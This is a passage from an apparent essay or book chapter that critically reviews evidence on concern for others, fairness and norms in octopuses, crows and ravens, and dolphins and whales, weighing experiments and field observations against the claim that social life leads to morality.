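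The octopuses at Jervis Bay are intelligent, normally solitary animals that have to live near each other, and so far they seem to fight, mate and tolerate one another. But the modern claim is about species that evolved in societies over millions of years, so these octopuses are a poor test of it. If depending on each other favours concern for others, they have had little opportunity to evolve it.

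### Hunting with fish

The day octopus (*Octopus cyanea*) cooperates more with fish than with other octopuses. It reaches into crevices for hidden prey, and fish of several species follow it and catch what escapes. Sampaio, Costa Seco and colleagues (2020), in *Octopuses punch fishes during collaborative interspecific hunting events*, recorded eight occasions in the Red Sea when an octopus flung out an arm and hit one of the fish. Sometimes the octopus then went straight for the prey, and the punch removed a competitor. At other times it made no attempt to get food. The researchers suggest the octopus may then have been acting out of spite, or punishing the fish to make it cooperate better later, but they did not show that any fish changed its behaviour.

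*Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) is based on 13 of these hunts, filmed during about 120 hours of diving. The researchers divided the hunts into 107 blocks of 100 seconds, tracked each animal in three dimensions and noted what happened when one moved away from another. If the second animal followed, the first had "pulled" it. If the first came back instead, the second had "anchored" it. Goatfish, especially blue ones, did most of the pulling and the octopus most of the anchoring, so in effect the goatfish proposed where to go and the octopus decided whether and when the group went.

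The octopus also seems to benefit. It hunts by spreading the web between its arms over a rock or piece of coral. Octopuses hunting alone did this 7.6 times per 100 seconds, for an average of 4.6 seconds. Those hunting with blue goatfish did it only 2.4 times per 100 seconds, but for an average of 13.8 seconds. In a separate field experiment, octopuses stayed longer over structures that contained food, so the longer attempts were probably more successful.

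Octopuses mostly punched blacktip groupers, which wait in ambush and do little of the searching. The octopuses punched less when blue goatfish were present and when the group was covering more ground. Sampaio and colleagues describe this as social competence. Because octopuses interact so little with their own species, it suggests that an animal can learn to manage partners without growing up in a society.

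However, the punches do not meet Powell's conditions for enforcing a norm, because a single octopus does the punching and its own meal is at stake. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* argues that having a body makes the welfare of others relevant to an agent's survival. In these hunts, a goatfish that finds prey is relevant to the octopus's survival, but this gives the octopus a reason to care about the fish's welfare only as far as that affects the search. The octopus has even less reason to care about a grouper that contributes nothing.

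### Octopuses on MDMA

The experiment most often cited as evidence that octopuses have a hidden social side used MDMA (ecstasy), a drug that makes people feel more sociable. Edsinger and Dölen (2018), in *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus*, put California two-spot octopuses one at a time into a tank with three chambers. One side chamber held an object and the other a male octopus in a perforated plastic container. After MDMA, the four octopuses in the main experiment spent longer in the male's chamber than they had without the drug, and the researchers reported that they touched his container with much of their undersides. Edsinger and Dölen concluded that the drug's social effects had been conserved since the common ancestor of octopuses and humans.

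Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019), commenting on the study, note that no octopus received a placebo between the two trials, so something other than the drug may have caused the change. Three of the four had already been in the same tank for an earlier experiment. They may have learned that the caged animals were harmless, or lost interest in them and regained it overnight. The published times for these three were also identical in two supposedly separate trials. When asked, Edsinger and Dölen confirmed that they had used the same data twice without saying so in their paper. It is also unclear whether the touching was social, because octopuses explore objects in the same way.

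Dölen herself called the results preliminary and said they needed replication, according to Neuroscience News' *Octopuses Given Ecstasy Reveal Genetic Link to Evolution of Social Behaviors*. Even a successful replication would show only that a drug makes octopuses more willing to approach each other. An octopus might approach because it is less afraid or more curious, without caring how the other octopus is doing.

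### Would anyone have noticed concern?

None of these studies gave a cephalopod the chance to help another when doing so would leave it worse off. At Jervis Bay, the researchers were looking for throws, fights, matings and reactions to being approached. Cephalopods seem to have become intelligent without any visible concern for others, but the lack of evidence for such concern may be partly because hardly anyone has looked for it.

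A test like the one with rats might be possible, since octopuses can open boxes. An experimenter could trap one octopus and see whether another would let it out, with food available elsewhere and room to leave. But the result would be hard to interpret, because the free octopus might open the box to eat the occupant or keep away for fear of being eaten. It is also unclear what distress looks like to an octopus, and Barton and Barrett use cephalopods as an example of how researchers project human mental traits onto other animals. The larger Pacific striped octopus would be a better subject than most, because a pair that shares food at least has a relationship in which concern could be useful.

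Because these tests have not been done, it is too early to say that cephalopods lack concern for others. There is still reason to expect little of it, since most never raise their young, keep a companion or need another member of their species except to mate. If a solitary octopus were found to care about a stranger, that would suggest concern can evolve without much social life, and so would not support the claim that social life leads to morality.

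## Helping and fairness in crows, ravens and jays

Crows, ravens and jays, unlike octopuses, have had many chances to help each other in experiments. In a typical experiment, one bird can deliver food to another but gets nothing extra for it. A bird that delivers the food may be concerned about the other bird, but it may also be repeating an action that once earned it a meal, giving in to a neighbour that pesters it, or hoping for a favour in return. Much of the work in these experiments goes into ruling out these other explanations.

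### Tokens and seesaws

One common method is to let an animal choose between two kinds of token. Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues (2019) used it on eight parrots, with an unusually full set of controls, in *Assessing African grey parrots' prosocial tendencies in a token choice paradigm*. The parrots exchanged coloured rings for food. One colour earned a seed for the chooser alone, and the other earned a seed for both the chooser and a partner next door. The chooser got one seed either way, so a preference for the second colour would look like generosity.

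To check whether the parrots understood this, the researchers repeated the test with the partner absent. The chooser could walk round and eat the second seed itself in some sessions but not in others. A parrot that understood the tokens should have favoured the generous colour only when it could reach the extra seed. To test whether the parrots expected favours in return, the researchers first let two parrots take turns choosing. The experimenter then took over the partner's turns and copied its earlier choices, so generosity could no longer earn a reward.

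The parrots were not generous when one bird did all the choosing. When they took turns, they became more generous and tended to match each other's choices, which looks more like trading than concern. But the control sessions suggest they did not fully understand what the tokens did, so their motives are unclear. Misunderstanding may also explain why carrion crows showed no generosity in a test that required them to transfer tokens.

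*Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, by Lisa Horn and colleagues (2020), used a simpler method, a seesaw at the edge of an aviary. When a bird landed on a perch at one end, its weight tipped the seesaw and brought food within reach of a second perch. The first bird could not get the food itself, and the food moved away again as soon as that bird left, so it had to stay on its perch until another bird took the food.

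The experiment had two controls. In the first, the seesaw held no food, so a bird that landed out of habit would land as often as in the real test. In the second, a fine net covered the food, so a bird that landed because the sight of food excited it would also keep landing. After every five trials, the researchers put food where the lander could get it, to check that the birds still wanted to eat. They analysed only the last two of five sessions, after each bird had had the chance to learn what the perch did.

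The study covered 72 birds in 11 groups, and 55 of the birds learned to use the apparatus. Only 12 of those 55 landed significantly more often in the real test than in both controls. The percentages in the table include only the food that those 12 birds delivered.

| Species | Helpers raise others' young | Nesting | Food delivered | Birds that passed both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Colonial | 98% and 64% (two groups) | 4 of 8 |
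| Carrion crow | Yes, in some cases | Territorial | 57% | 2 of 6 |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | Colonial | 33% | 2 of 10 |
| Rook | No | Colonial | 2% | 1 of 3 |
| New Caledonian crow | Unknown, assumed not | Territorial | 70% and 0% (two groups) | 1 of 5 |
| Common raven | No | Territorial | 21% | 1 of 7 |
| Large-billed crow | No | Territorial | 16% | 1 of 9 |
| Siberian jay | No | Territorial | 0% and 0% (two groups) | 0 of 7 |

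Habit and excitement do not easily explain the magpies' results, because the birds kept landing on a perch that never fed them, and did so mainly when another bird could eat. In the successful group of New Caledonian crows, a juvenile delivered 95 per cent of the food, which is surprising because nobody has reported young crows of this species feeding others in the wild.

It is less clear from the controls why the birds wanted others to eat. The donors lived with the recipients, so they may have benefited later from helping them. Close kinship might also explain some of the generosity, but the researchers did not know how the birds were related in about half of the groups.

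### Social life or shared nesting?

All eight species live and forage in groups for at least part of their lives, yet some groups delivered nearly all the food and others none. Group living alone cannot explain the difference. Horn and colleagues looked at cooperative breeding, in which birds other than the parents help raise the young, and colonial nesting, in which many pairs nest close together instead of defending separate territories. Both habits require birds to tolerate others near their eggs and chicks. Cooperative breeding also extends parental care to other birds' young, so a link with generosity would fit the idea that wider obligations grew out of care for offspring.

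A delivery succeeds only if another bird arrives in time, so the main analysis counted landings instead, in 51 birds of known sex. Over two sessions, males of colonial species made about 15 more landings than males of territorial species. This result held in all eight repeats of the analysis, each of which left out a different species. Females of cooperatively breeding species made about 10 more landings than other females, but this held in only two of the repeats. Closely related species were not especially alike, which suggests that the birds' way of life mattered more than their ancestry.

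These links are still fairly weak evidence. Only two of the species breed cooperatively, and one of them, the azure-winged magpie, also nests in colonies, so a trait peculiar to that species could be mistaken for an effect of how it breeds. The analysis also includes landings by the many birds that failed the controls and may have landed for reasons other than helping. Among the 12 birds that passed, there was no significant link with cooperative breeding or colonial nesting, but a sample that small was very unlikely to show one. The low scores for rooks and Siberian jays may also be misleading. Only three of the 12 rooks would use the apparatus, and the jays were the only birds tested in the wild, where they had more distractions.

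Horn and colleagues suggest that males in a colony feed others to advertise their strength, since fights with close neighbours would be harmful. Females that depend on helpers may give them food so that they stay. Such benefits could explain why generosity evolved, but they don't show that the birds give food in order to gain them.

At most, then, the results suggest that certain ways of sharing a nest site or raising young favour generosity, not that social life in general does. An unknown intelligent species could be very social but defend its nest as ravens do.

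### Unequal pay

A bird that feeds others might still not care how food is divided. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal's *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003) reports the best-known test of this kind of fairness, in five female capuchin monkeys. Each monkey traded a small stone to the experimenter for a piece of cucumber. The monkeys completed 95 per cent of these trades when a partner also got cucumber, but only 60 per cent when the partner got a grape, which they much preferred, according to Arab News' *Monkeys Know Life Isn’t Fair, and It’s Not Just Sour Grapes*. They refused even more often when the partner got a grape without trading a stone for it.

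Brosnan and de Waal concluded that the monkeys disliked unequal treatment. But the monkeys also refused more often when the experimenter put the grape in an empty cage. The partner may still have made some difference, because refusals tended to increase during a session when a partner was present and decrease when the cage was empty. It is hard to be sure with only five monkeys.

A refusal is also an odd way to protest against inequality. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review, compares these experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and another either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A monkey that throws away its cucumber makes the outcome more unequal, because its partner still gets the grape.

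Wascher and Bugnyar (2013), in *Behavioral Responses to Inequity in Reward Distribution and Working Effort*, adapted the test for six carrion crows and four ravens, which exchanged stones for cheese or for grapes, the less valued food. The experimenter showed each bird its reward before the exchange. Each bird had 48 trials in each condition, and adding up the published counts for all ten gives these totals:

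| Condition | Exchanges completed, out of 480 | Food refused after an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Both birds work for the same food | 433 (90%) | 10 |
| Partner gets the same food as a gift | 386 (80%) | 9 |
| Partner works for cheese, subject for a grape | 357 (74%) | 74 |
| Subject works alone for a grape | 338 (70%) | 20 |

The birds completed fewer exchanges when the partner got cheese, but they were no more willing to work for a grape when they were alone, so they may simply have thought a grape wasn't worth the work. The refusals in the last column are better evidence of a reaction to the partner. Birds handed over the stone and then refused the grape, leaving themselves with nothing, 74 times when the partner was getting cheese and 20 times when they were alone. However, three of the ten birds account for 56 of the 74 refusals, so the difference may reflect those individuals more than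 crows and ravens in general.

Food quality cannot explain why the birds worked less when the partner got the same food as a gift, but Wascher and Bugnyar suggest that a bird that sees another get free food may expect some too. They were cautious about calling any of this inequity aversion, whereas *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a review of corvid minds, treats the birds' response to the gift as a demonstration of it.

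In a second task, the subject got nothing for its stone. The birds worked far less, and about equally little whether the partner got a grape, the partner also got nothing, or the subject was alone. They seem to have minded working for nothing, regardless of what the partner got.

Kea, large parrots from New Zealand, gave a similar result. Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017), in *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion*, tested four young males, with pet food as the better reward and peanuts as the worse one. The kea exchanged tokens for peanuts about as readily when a partner got pet food or a free peanut as when both birds worked for peanuts. They exchanged less when they got nothing, whether or not a partner was there. Four birds are too few to rule out a modest effect. Heaney and colleagues chose kea because the birds have complex social lives but do not seem to cooperate much in the wild.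 The result fits Brosnan's proposal that only species that are both social and cooperative evolve a dislike of inequity.

### Disappointment with the experimenter

An animal might refuse cucumber because it expected a grape, whatever its partner got. It might also be disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given it a grape and did not. An experiment on chimpanzees separated these explanations by having either a person or a machine distribute the food, with or without a partner present. If the chimpanzees had minded inequality, the partner's presence should have mattered. They refused more often when a person distributed the food, whether or not a partner was present. *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* (Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023) reports that disappointment affected refusals in macaques too, though the partner's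 presence also had an effect.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, then tested the two explanations on most of the existing data. They obtained the original records of 23 studies, including those on capuchins, kea, crows and ravens, covering 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. When a partner got a better deal, the estimated odds of a refusal (refusals divided by acceptances) were about 29 per cent higher, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). When the experimenter handled better food or a partner ate it, the odds were about 67 per cent higher, which was significant (p = 0.03).

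The most informative comparison used only trials in which the animal's attention was drawn to better food, and tested whether the animal refused more often when a partner did better. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero. The 95 per cent interval ran from about 32 per cent lower odds of refusal to 41 per cent higher, so a moderate effect is still possible. Ritov and colleagues could also have missed an effect found in only one species, and they left out dogs and tasks in which the animals have to cooperate. But disappointment explained the evidence that had made animal fairness seem widespread at least as well as a sense of fairness did.

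In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) later repeated the chimpanzee experiment with six bonobos. The bonobos refused more often when a partner got better food. Refusals were most common when a machine gave the partner the better food, which disappointment with a person cannot explain. But the bonobos did not react in the same way when a person distributed the food, and the researchers had no good explanation for the difference. Nobody has published a comparable test on corvids, for which the case for fairness still depends largely on ten birds.

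### Working together and being cheated

Corvids can also solve problems that require two birds. In *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition* (2015), Jelbert, Singh and colleagues put a box between two cages. A stone dropped through a hole in the box released food on both sides, but one crow had the stone and only the other could reach the hole. All twelve crows began passing stones within 21 trials.

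The researchers tested whether the crows knew why this worked by giving six of them a second box, which held less attractive food but needed no partner. A crow that understood its partner's role should have passed the stone when the partner was there and otherwise used the second box. On average, the crows passed the stone in 6 of 20 trials with a partner and 4.7 of 20 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the six showed the expected pattern. They were probably repeating a habit from their training, in which they dropped stones into the same kind of box.

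The crows also kept passing stones when the partner got more or better food than they did. In the most unequal trials, the partner got about 25 times as much meat. The crows may not have minded the inequality, but they also passed stones to an empty cage, so they may not have been paying much attention to what the partner ate.

Ravens did notice how a shared task turned out for themselves. Massen, Ritter and Bugnyar (2015), in *Tolerance and reward equity predict cooperation in ravens (Corvus corax)*, put two pieces of cheese on a platform outside an aviary and threaded a string through the platform. Two ravens could bring it in by pulling both ends of the string at once, but if only one pulled, the string came out. Seven ravens that could choose their partners succeeded in 397 of 600 trials, while nine ravens tested in assigned pairs succeeded in only 314 of 1,152. In both cases, birds that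 tolerated each other near food did best.

The ravens did not seem to understand that they needed a partner. When alone, they pulled the string in 243 of 288 trials. When a partner was on its way, they waited for it and succeeded in only 5 of 288 trials. Massen and colleagues suggest that the experimenter may have encouraged this haste by quickly taking the string back after a failed pull. When wild ravens compete for food, they adjust their behaviour depending on whether they need a partner.

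Sometimes one raven drove its partner away after a successful pull and took both pieces of cheese. The cheated bird was then less likely to pull in the next trial. Massen and colleagues compare this to tit for tat, in which each player does what the other did last time. But a raven might stop pulling simply because its last effort earned it nothing. Massen and colleagues reply that friends resumed cooperating sooner than other pairs after one bird cheated, so the birds were also responding to their partner. This suggests that friendship keeps cooperation going, but does not show that the cheated bird thought the division was unfair.

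Withdrawing did not discourage cheating, if that was its purpose. A raven that had just taken both pieces was more likely than usual to do so again.

### Comfort and concealment

Some of the best evidence of concern in corvids comes from how ravens behave after fights. *Do Ravens Show Consolation?* (Fraser and Bugnyar, 2010) reports only weak evidence that former opponents reconciled, but strong evidence that bystanders made friendly contact with the victim. The victim sometimes approached first, but bystanders also approached unprompted. The victim and bystander were likely to have a valuable relationship already.

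Friendly contact may well comfort the victim, but that may not be the bystander's aim. *Monkey see, monkey feel?*, a study of marmosets, points out that fights can upset bystanders too, so they may seek contact to calm themselves. Bystanders might also be trying to stop the victim from taking out its anger on them.

*Wild jackdaws respond to their partner's distress, but not with consolation* describes an experiment designed to avoid these problems. The researchers exposed incubating females to something stressful while their mates were away. The males had not seen what happened, and there had been no fight whose consequences they might fear. Jackdaws pair for life, and each partner depends almost entirely on the other to breed successfully, so one would expect them to console each other. The males responded to their mates' distress but did not console them. Ravens may differ from jackdaws,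 but a bird that notices a companion's distress does not always comfort it.

Corvids also use their understanding of others to compete. Many of them hide food to eat later, and other birds steal it. In the seesaw experiment, even dominant birds rarely guarded the apparatus for long, because they kept leaving to hide food out of the others' sight. Siberian jays depend on hidden stores to survive the winter, and Horn and colleagues suggest that this mostly selfish hoarding may be another reason they delivered no food. Massen and colleagues cite evidence that ravens deceive others while hiding food. Ravens also use their knowledge of other ravens' relationships to prevent rivals from forming strong alliances.

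A bird that knows what another can see or wants could use this knowledge to feed a hungry companion or to keep its own food from that companion. Greater intelligence would make a raven better at both, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to make ravens kinder overall.

### Corvids and the five moral tests

In corvids, the evidence for humanlike morality is strongest for helping. Azure-winged magpies delivered food to other birds in both groups tested, and the controls make habit an unlikely explanation. It is less certain that the magpies were responding to the recipients' need, because the researchers did not compare hungry recipients with well-fed ones. Helping also required little more from the donor than time on a perch.

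The evidence for fairness is much weaker. A few crows and ravens refused food when a partner got something better, and ravens that had been cheated lost interest in cooperating, but in each case the bird that reacted was the one that got less. None of these experiments shows a corvid objecting because another bird got too little.

These studies do not show bystanders enforcing a rule either. A cheated raven stopped working, and when ravens were tested in pairs, there was no third bird to intervene. Egg-policing insects provide much stronger evidence of bystander enforcement than corvids do.

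Whenever two ravens divided the cheese unequally, one had displaced the other, and the winner was usually the higher-ranking bird. The researchers never saw a raven hold back and let its partner have both pieces. In an earlier phase of the seesaw study, members of most groups got fairly equal access to food, but the dominant birds may only have been away hiding what they had already taken, rather than showing restraint.

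The generosity experiments provide almost no evidence of how corvids treat outsiders, because researchers tested the birds with members of their own group or familiar partners. A magpie that reliably feeds its companions might feed a stranger or chase it away.

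## Care, alliances and coercion among dolphins and whales

Most of what we know about how dolphins and whales treat each other comes from watching them at sea, because animals as large as sperm whales can't be tested with laboratory apparatus. Researchers have followed some of these animals for decades and recognise them individually, so they can record which ones spend time together. But births, deaths and fights mostly happen out of sight, and much of the evidence about these events comes from single sightings.

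Young cetaceans depend on others for a long time. A sperm whale calf needs milk for at least two years. Mongabay's *Family and friends help sperm whale mother and newborn during birth* (2026) reports that other whales, some of them unrelated to the calf, stay with it at the surface while its mother hunts. Female sperm whales live with their young in units of one or more maternal lines. Killer whales also form stable groups around older females. *Soundwatch*, a study of whale-watching boats off Washington State and British Columbia, reports that these pods range from two animals to dozens.

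Learned calls help cetaceans keep track of each other. Each bottlenose dolphin has a signature whistle, which other dolphins use to recognise it, much as people use names. Sperm whales exchange short patterns of clicks called codas, and many social units form a clan that shares a dialect of codas.

### Help at a birth

On 8 July 2023, researchers off the Caribbean island of Dominica came across a unit of 11 sperm whales and filmed a birth from the air. In *Description of a collaborative sperm whale birth*, Aluma, Baron and colleagues report that the delivery took about 34 minutes, during which other females repeatedly dived beneath the mother. Afterwards, the adults squeezed the newborn between their bodies and lifted it onto their heads, sometimes almost clear of the water. They kept lifting it at intervals for about three hours. The newborn probably needed this help, because newborn sperm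 whales tend to sink and its tail was still folded.

The unit contains two maternal lines that usually feed apart. In *Cooperation by non-kin during birth underpins sperm whale social complexity* (2026), Maalouf, DelPreto and colleagues used a computer to track the whales in drone footage and found that members of both lines took turns lifting the calf. In Cyprus Mail's *When a sperm whale gives birth the mother gets help* (2026), Maalouf suggests that sperm whale society may rest on more than close family bonds. This is good evidence of help beyond close kin, but the helpers all belonged to the same unit, which researchers first photographed in 1996, and a whale that lifts a companion's calf may later need a babysitter for her own.

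About 15 minutes after the birth, short-finned pilot whales came within 10 metres of the sperm whales, and groups of 10 to 30 kept approaching over the next two hours. At least one adult female sperm whale always stayed between the pilot whales and the newborn, and some adult sperm whales opened their jaws at pilot whales that came too close. One pilot whale rammed the female nearest the calf. The pilot whales did not harm the calf, and it is unclear whether they were threatening it, harassing the adults or playing.

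The recordings are unusually detailed, but they cover only one birth. Aluma and colleagues list five earlier published accounts of sperm whale births, three of them from whaling. Two of the five describe adults supporting the newborn. In a third, 18 sperm whales were present and the adults did not help, though the whaling may have disturbed them.

Groups have lifted newborn calves in four species of toothed whale, but in the few baleen whale births that scientists have described, only the mother did so. Aluma and colleagues suggest that group lifting may have begun in a common ancestor of those four species, more than 34 million years ago. If so, the four species are only one case of convergence with human help at births, and even that may have grown out of the maternal care that all mammals inherited. The behaviour may instead have evolved several times.

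### Injured, hungry and dead companions

People have told stories for centuries about dolphins helping companions in distress. Chung, Ho and colleagues (2022) used a drone to film one case of such care, described in *First Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Observation of Epimeletic Behavior in Indo-Pacific Humpback Dolphins*. Film makes a report more reliable, but a single case cannot show how often dolphins abandon injured companions.

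The evidence on food sharing in killer whales is more systematic. *Infanticide in a mammal-eating killer whale population* (Towers, Hallé and colleagues, 2018) cites long-term research showing that mothers past breeding age improve their adult sons' survival by sharing prey and knowledge with them. Older males father more calves, so kin selection can explain why this help evolved. That explanation does not imply that the mothers are calculating, any more than the mother in Pinker's example is when she sits up with her sick child.

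Some mothers also stay with a calf after it has died. In 2018 a killer whale called Tahlequah carried her dead newborn for 17 days off Washington State and British Columbia. Many people saw this as grief, and it is hard to see what she gained from it. But this is an anecdote about a mother's attachment to her own calf, and killer whales sometimes carry dead calves for other reasons.

### A mother and son kill a newborn

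On 2 December 2016, Towers and colleagues were following two families of mammal-eating killer whales near Vancouver Island. One was a 32-year-old male and his mother, who was at least 46. The other included a newborn. After some splashing, the male swam past the research boat with the newborn's tail in his mouth. The calf probably drowned, because the male kept swimming forward and gave it no chance to breathe. The calf's mother rammed him hard enough to send blood and water into the air, while his own mother tried to get between them.

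The male and his mother kept the body for at least 220 minutes and took turns carrying it. At one point his mother pushed it ahead of her with its head above the surface. An observer who arrived only then might have thought she was grieving for a grandchild.

There was no sign that they ate the calf. Towers and colleagues think the most likely explanation is sexual selection. A female killer whale can become fertile again 1 to 4 months after giving birth if she is not nursing, compared with 5 to 32 months if she is. Killing the calf could therefore have given the male an earlier chance to mate with its mother, and his own mother a chance of more grandchildren. This is unproven because the researchers had no DNA from the male or the calf, and the calf's mother had not yet had another calf when they published.

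It was the first lethal attack within this population that researchers had seen in more than 5,300 photographed encounters since 1973. Such killings may be rare, but researchers could also easily miss a short struggle under water. There is also evidence of infanticide in three species of dolphin, including dead bottlenose calves with injuries apparently inflicted by other dolphins, and observations of adults ramming calves or forcing them under water.

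Killer whales that help each other hunt or survive can also help each other kill a rival's calf. An old female who helped her son do this was probably acting on the same bond that leads mothers to share food with their grown sons. If she cared about her son's interests, that would help explain why she took part.

### Allied males in Shark Bay

The male bottlenose dolphins of Shark Bay, Western Australia, provide much more systematic evidence about alliances. Two or three males herd a female together and keep her with them for hours to weeks. Males chase, ram and bite females, and females tend to have new tooth marks during the parts of their reproductive cycle when males compete for them. Some females escape, and rival males take others.

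Each pair or trio belongs to a larger team of 4 to 14 males, most of them unrelated. The team tries to steal females from other teams and defends the ones it already has. A team can last for decades, and its membership rarely changes except through death. Some teams support one another in fights over females.

Connor, Krützen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic intergroup alliances increase access to a contested resource*, studied 121 of these males between 2001 and 2006. They measured the bond between two males by how often they were together, excluding times when they were feeding or herding a female. Among 102 males in 12 teams, those with stronger bonds to their teammates spent more of their time herding females and kept a female for longer. Males with stronger bonds to males in other teams also kept a female for longer, but did not herd more often. Team size made no clear difference.

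These are correlations, so a male's skill at herding females might attract friends as well as result from having them. But Connor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that males with strong bonds in their team father more calves. Natural selection therefore seems to have favoured males that are good at making and keeping friends, at least partly because friends help them control females.

Males also seem to think of their teammates as a group. King, Connor and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation-based concept formation in male bottlenose dolphins*, played the signature whistles of absent allies to 14 males from three teams that supported each other, and filmed the responses from a drone. The males responded in all 20 trials that used a teammate's whistle and in 15 of the 20 that used the whistle of a male from an allied team. They also responded for about a minute longer to teammates and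 swam about 20 metres further towards the sound.

Neither the strength of the bond between two males nor how often they had herded a female together predicted the response. Some males in different teams spent as much time together as teammates did, and most had known each other since they were young, so familiarity does not explain the result. King and colleagues conclude that males classify each other by their history of cooperation in the team. The sample was small, with only three teams, but the result suggests that a dolphin can recognise an ally as a member of its team even when the two are not especially close.

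Allied males also stroke each other, which seems to serve much the same purpose as grooming in primates. They remember who has helped them and turn towards a teammate's call. Friendship and mutual care would need these abilities, but here they help males hold a female captive. Shark Bay can count as a case of convergence under the modern claim, since Connor and colleagues know of no other species apart from humans with such extensive alliances between groups. But the convergence is in the ability to cooperate, which the males use to coerce females and fight other males.

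Not all bottlenose dolphin populations cooperate in this way. *Male alliance behaviour and mating access varies with habitat* (Connor, Cioffi and colleagues, 2017) reports that some populations have no male alliances and others have only pairs. If similar brains can produce such different societies, intelligence alone does not determine how males treat females.

### Killing without eating

Dolphins also kill animals they do not eat. Off Scotland and California, bottlenose dolphins have battered harbour porpoises to death and left the bodies. Fish-eating killer whales off Washington State and British Columbia have killed porpoises in the same way. *Agonistic interactions initiated by adult bottlenose dolphins on Antillean manatee calves* describes similar aggression off Belize. The researchers looked for behaviour such as trying to submerge a calf, hitting it or throwing it into the air.

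Nobody knows why dolphins attack porpoises. They may be playing or practising for a hunt, and in bottlenose dolphins the attacks may be an extension of infanticide, since a porpoise is about the size of a dolphin calf. All of these explanations could hold without the attackers wanting the porpoise to suffer, but if they notice its distress, it is not enough to stop them.

### Humpbacks that interrupt killer whales

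Humpback whales provide the best-known evidence that cetaceans might care about other species. They sometimes approach and chase killer whales that are attacking a seal or another whale. *Humpback whales interfering when mammal-eating killer whales attack other species* (Pitman, Deecke and colleagues, 2016) compiles accounts of 115 interactions between humpbacks and killer whales, recorded by at least 54 observers between 1951 and 2012.

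In 56 of these cases, the killer whales had prey that could be identified as a humpback or another species. Only six were humpbacks. More than half of the other 50 were sea lions. In at least 31 of the 56 cases, humpbacks mobbed the killer whales by chasing them, bellowing, or slashing with their flippers and tails. Some had travelled more than three kilometres, and humpbacks stayed at the killing of one gray whale calf for over seven hours.

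Some observers believed the humpbacks were protecting the victims. In Antarctica, one humpback took a Weddell seal onto its chest during an attack by killer whales. But Pitman and his colleagues disagreed about a video of humpbacks striking the water near a sea lion. Pitman thought they were swatting at the killer whales, while four co-authors thought they were trying to hit the sea lion.

Pitman and colleagues suggest that humpbacks first respond to the calls of attacking killer whales, without knowing what the victim is. Their response could be misdirected defence of their own species. Killer whales seldom endanger healthy adult humpbacks but do kill their calves, and humpbacks sometimes travel a long way to help defend a calf that is not their own.

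Hamilton's rule shows how a habit of rescuing animals under attack could spread among humpbacks even if most of the victims are sea lions. Suppose one attack in nine is on another humpback, roughly the proportion in these records, and that the rescuer's relatedness to it is 1/8, an invented figure. Selection then favors rescuing if 1/9 × 1/8 × *B* > *C*, so the benefit to the humpback under attack (*B*) must be more than 72 times the cost to the rescuer (*C*). That seems possible when the victim might otherwise die and the rescuer loses an hour or two of feeding. If the whales are unrelated, the habit would need some other benefit, such as similar help in return.

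This explains why a humpback might set out, but not why it would stay once it could see that the victim was a sea lion. Pitman and colleagues found no apparent benefit in continuing and could not rule out altruism towards other species, "even if unintentional". Concern for the sea lion would explain why the humpback stays, but so would a reaction to killer whales that persists whatever the victim is. A reed warbler similarly keeps feeding a cuckoo chick several times its own size, which few people would attribute to concern for cuckoos. Harassing killer whales might also discourage them from hunting nearby.

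The records are not enough to establish which of these explanations is right, partly because they include only occasions when humpbacks and killer whales interacted. If every nearby humpback ignored an attack on a seal, that attack would not be among the 115. The interventions also usually failed. Of the 44 victims from other species whose fate observers recorded, 36 died, though some were probably dead before the humpbacks arrived.

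Misdirected defence seems the better explanation for most of these cases, since humpbacks already have good reason to confront killer whales. An experimenter could test this by playing humpbacks the calls of attacking killer whales and the calls of a distressed seal, each on its own. If a humpback consistently responded to the seal calls without hearing killer whales, that would be far better evidence of concern for outsiders than anything in the corvid experiments.

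### Traditions and norms

Some cetacean groups live very differently from their neighbours. Off the coast of Washington State and British Columbia, one type of killer whale eats mostly salmon and another marine mammals. The two are not known to interbreed. According to *Increased presence of mammal-eating killer whales in the Salish Sea*, they usually have no direct contact, and the mammal-eaters often change course to avoid the fish-eaters. Genes may explain some of their differences, since *Soundwatch* notes that the types also differ genetically and in body form. The sperm whales' clan dialects are a clearer example of group culture.

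The biologists Hal Whitehead and Luke Rendell argue that cetaceans may have social norms too. In one of their examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sperm whales diving close together may moderate their powerful sonar clicks to avoid damaging each other's hearing. The philosophers Sarah Vincent, Rebecca Ring and Kristin Andrews have argued that great apes and cetaceans take part in normative practices.

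Sceptics reply that a tradition is not necessarily a norm. A young killer whale may eat only salmon because it learned to hunt from its mother, even if other whales wouldn't object to it eating a seal. Sperm whales might moderate their clicks near each other simply because loud overlapping echoes are hard to interpret. To show that either behaviour is a norm, researchers would need to know how other whales respond to one that behaves differently.

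Some sceptics would be convinced only by punishment from a bystander. The mother who rammed her calf's killer was defending her own offspring, so her attack does not show that killer whales have a rule against infanticide. Fitzpatrick mentions a claim that dolphins, like dogs and wolves, ostracise animals that play too roughly. This is closer to enforcement, but a dolphin may stay away from a rough playmate just to avoid getting hurt. On Powell's definition, the case for norms is much stronger in honeybees than in dolphins.

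The philosopher Evan Westra and colleagues think this standard is too narrow. On their account, a group can maintain a norm by punishing those who break it, but also by rewarding those who conform, for example by including them or choosing them as partners. People also enforce many everyday norms by milder means than punishment by a bystander. Researchers who looked only for punishment might miss norms that whales and dolphins maintain more gently.

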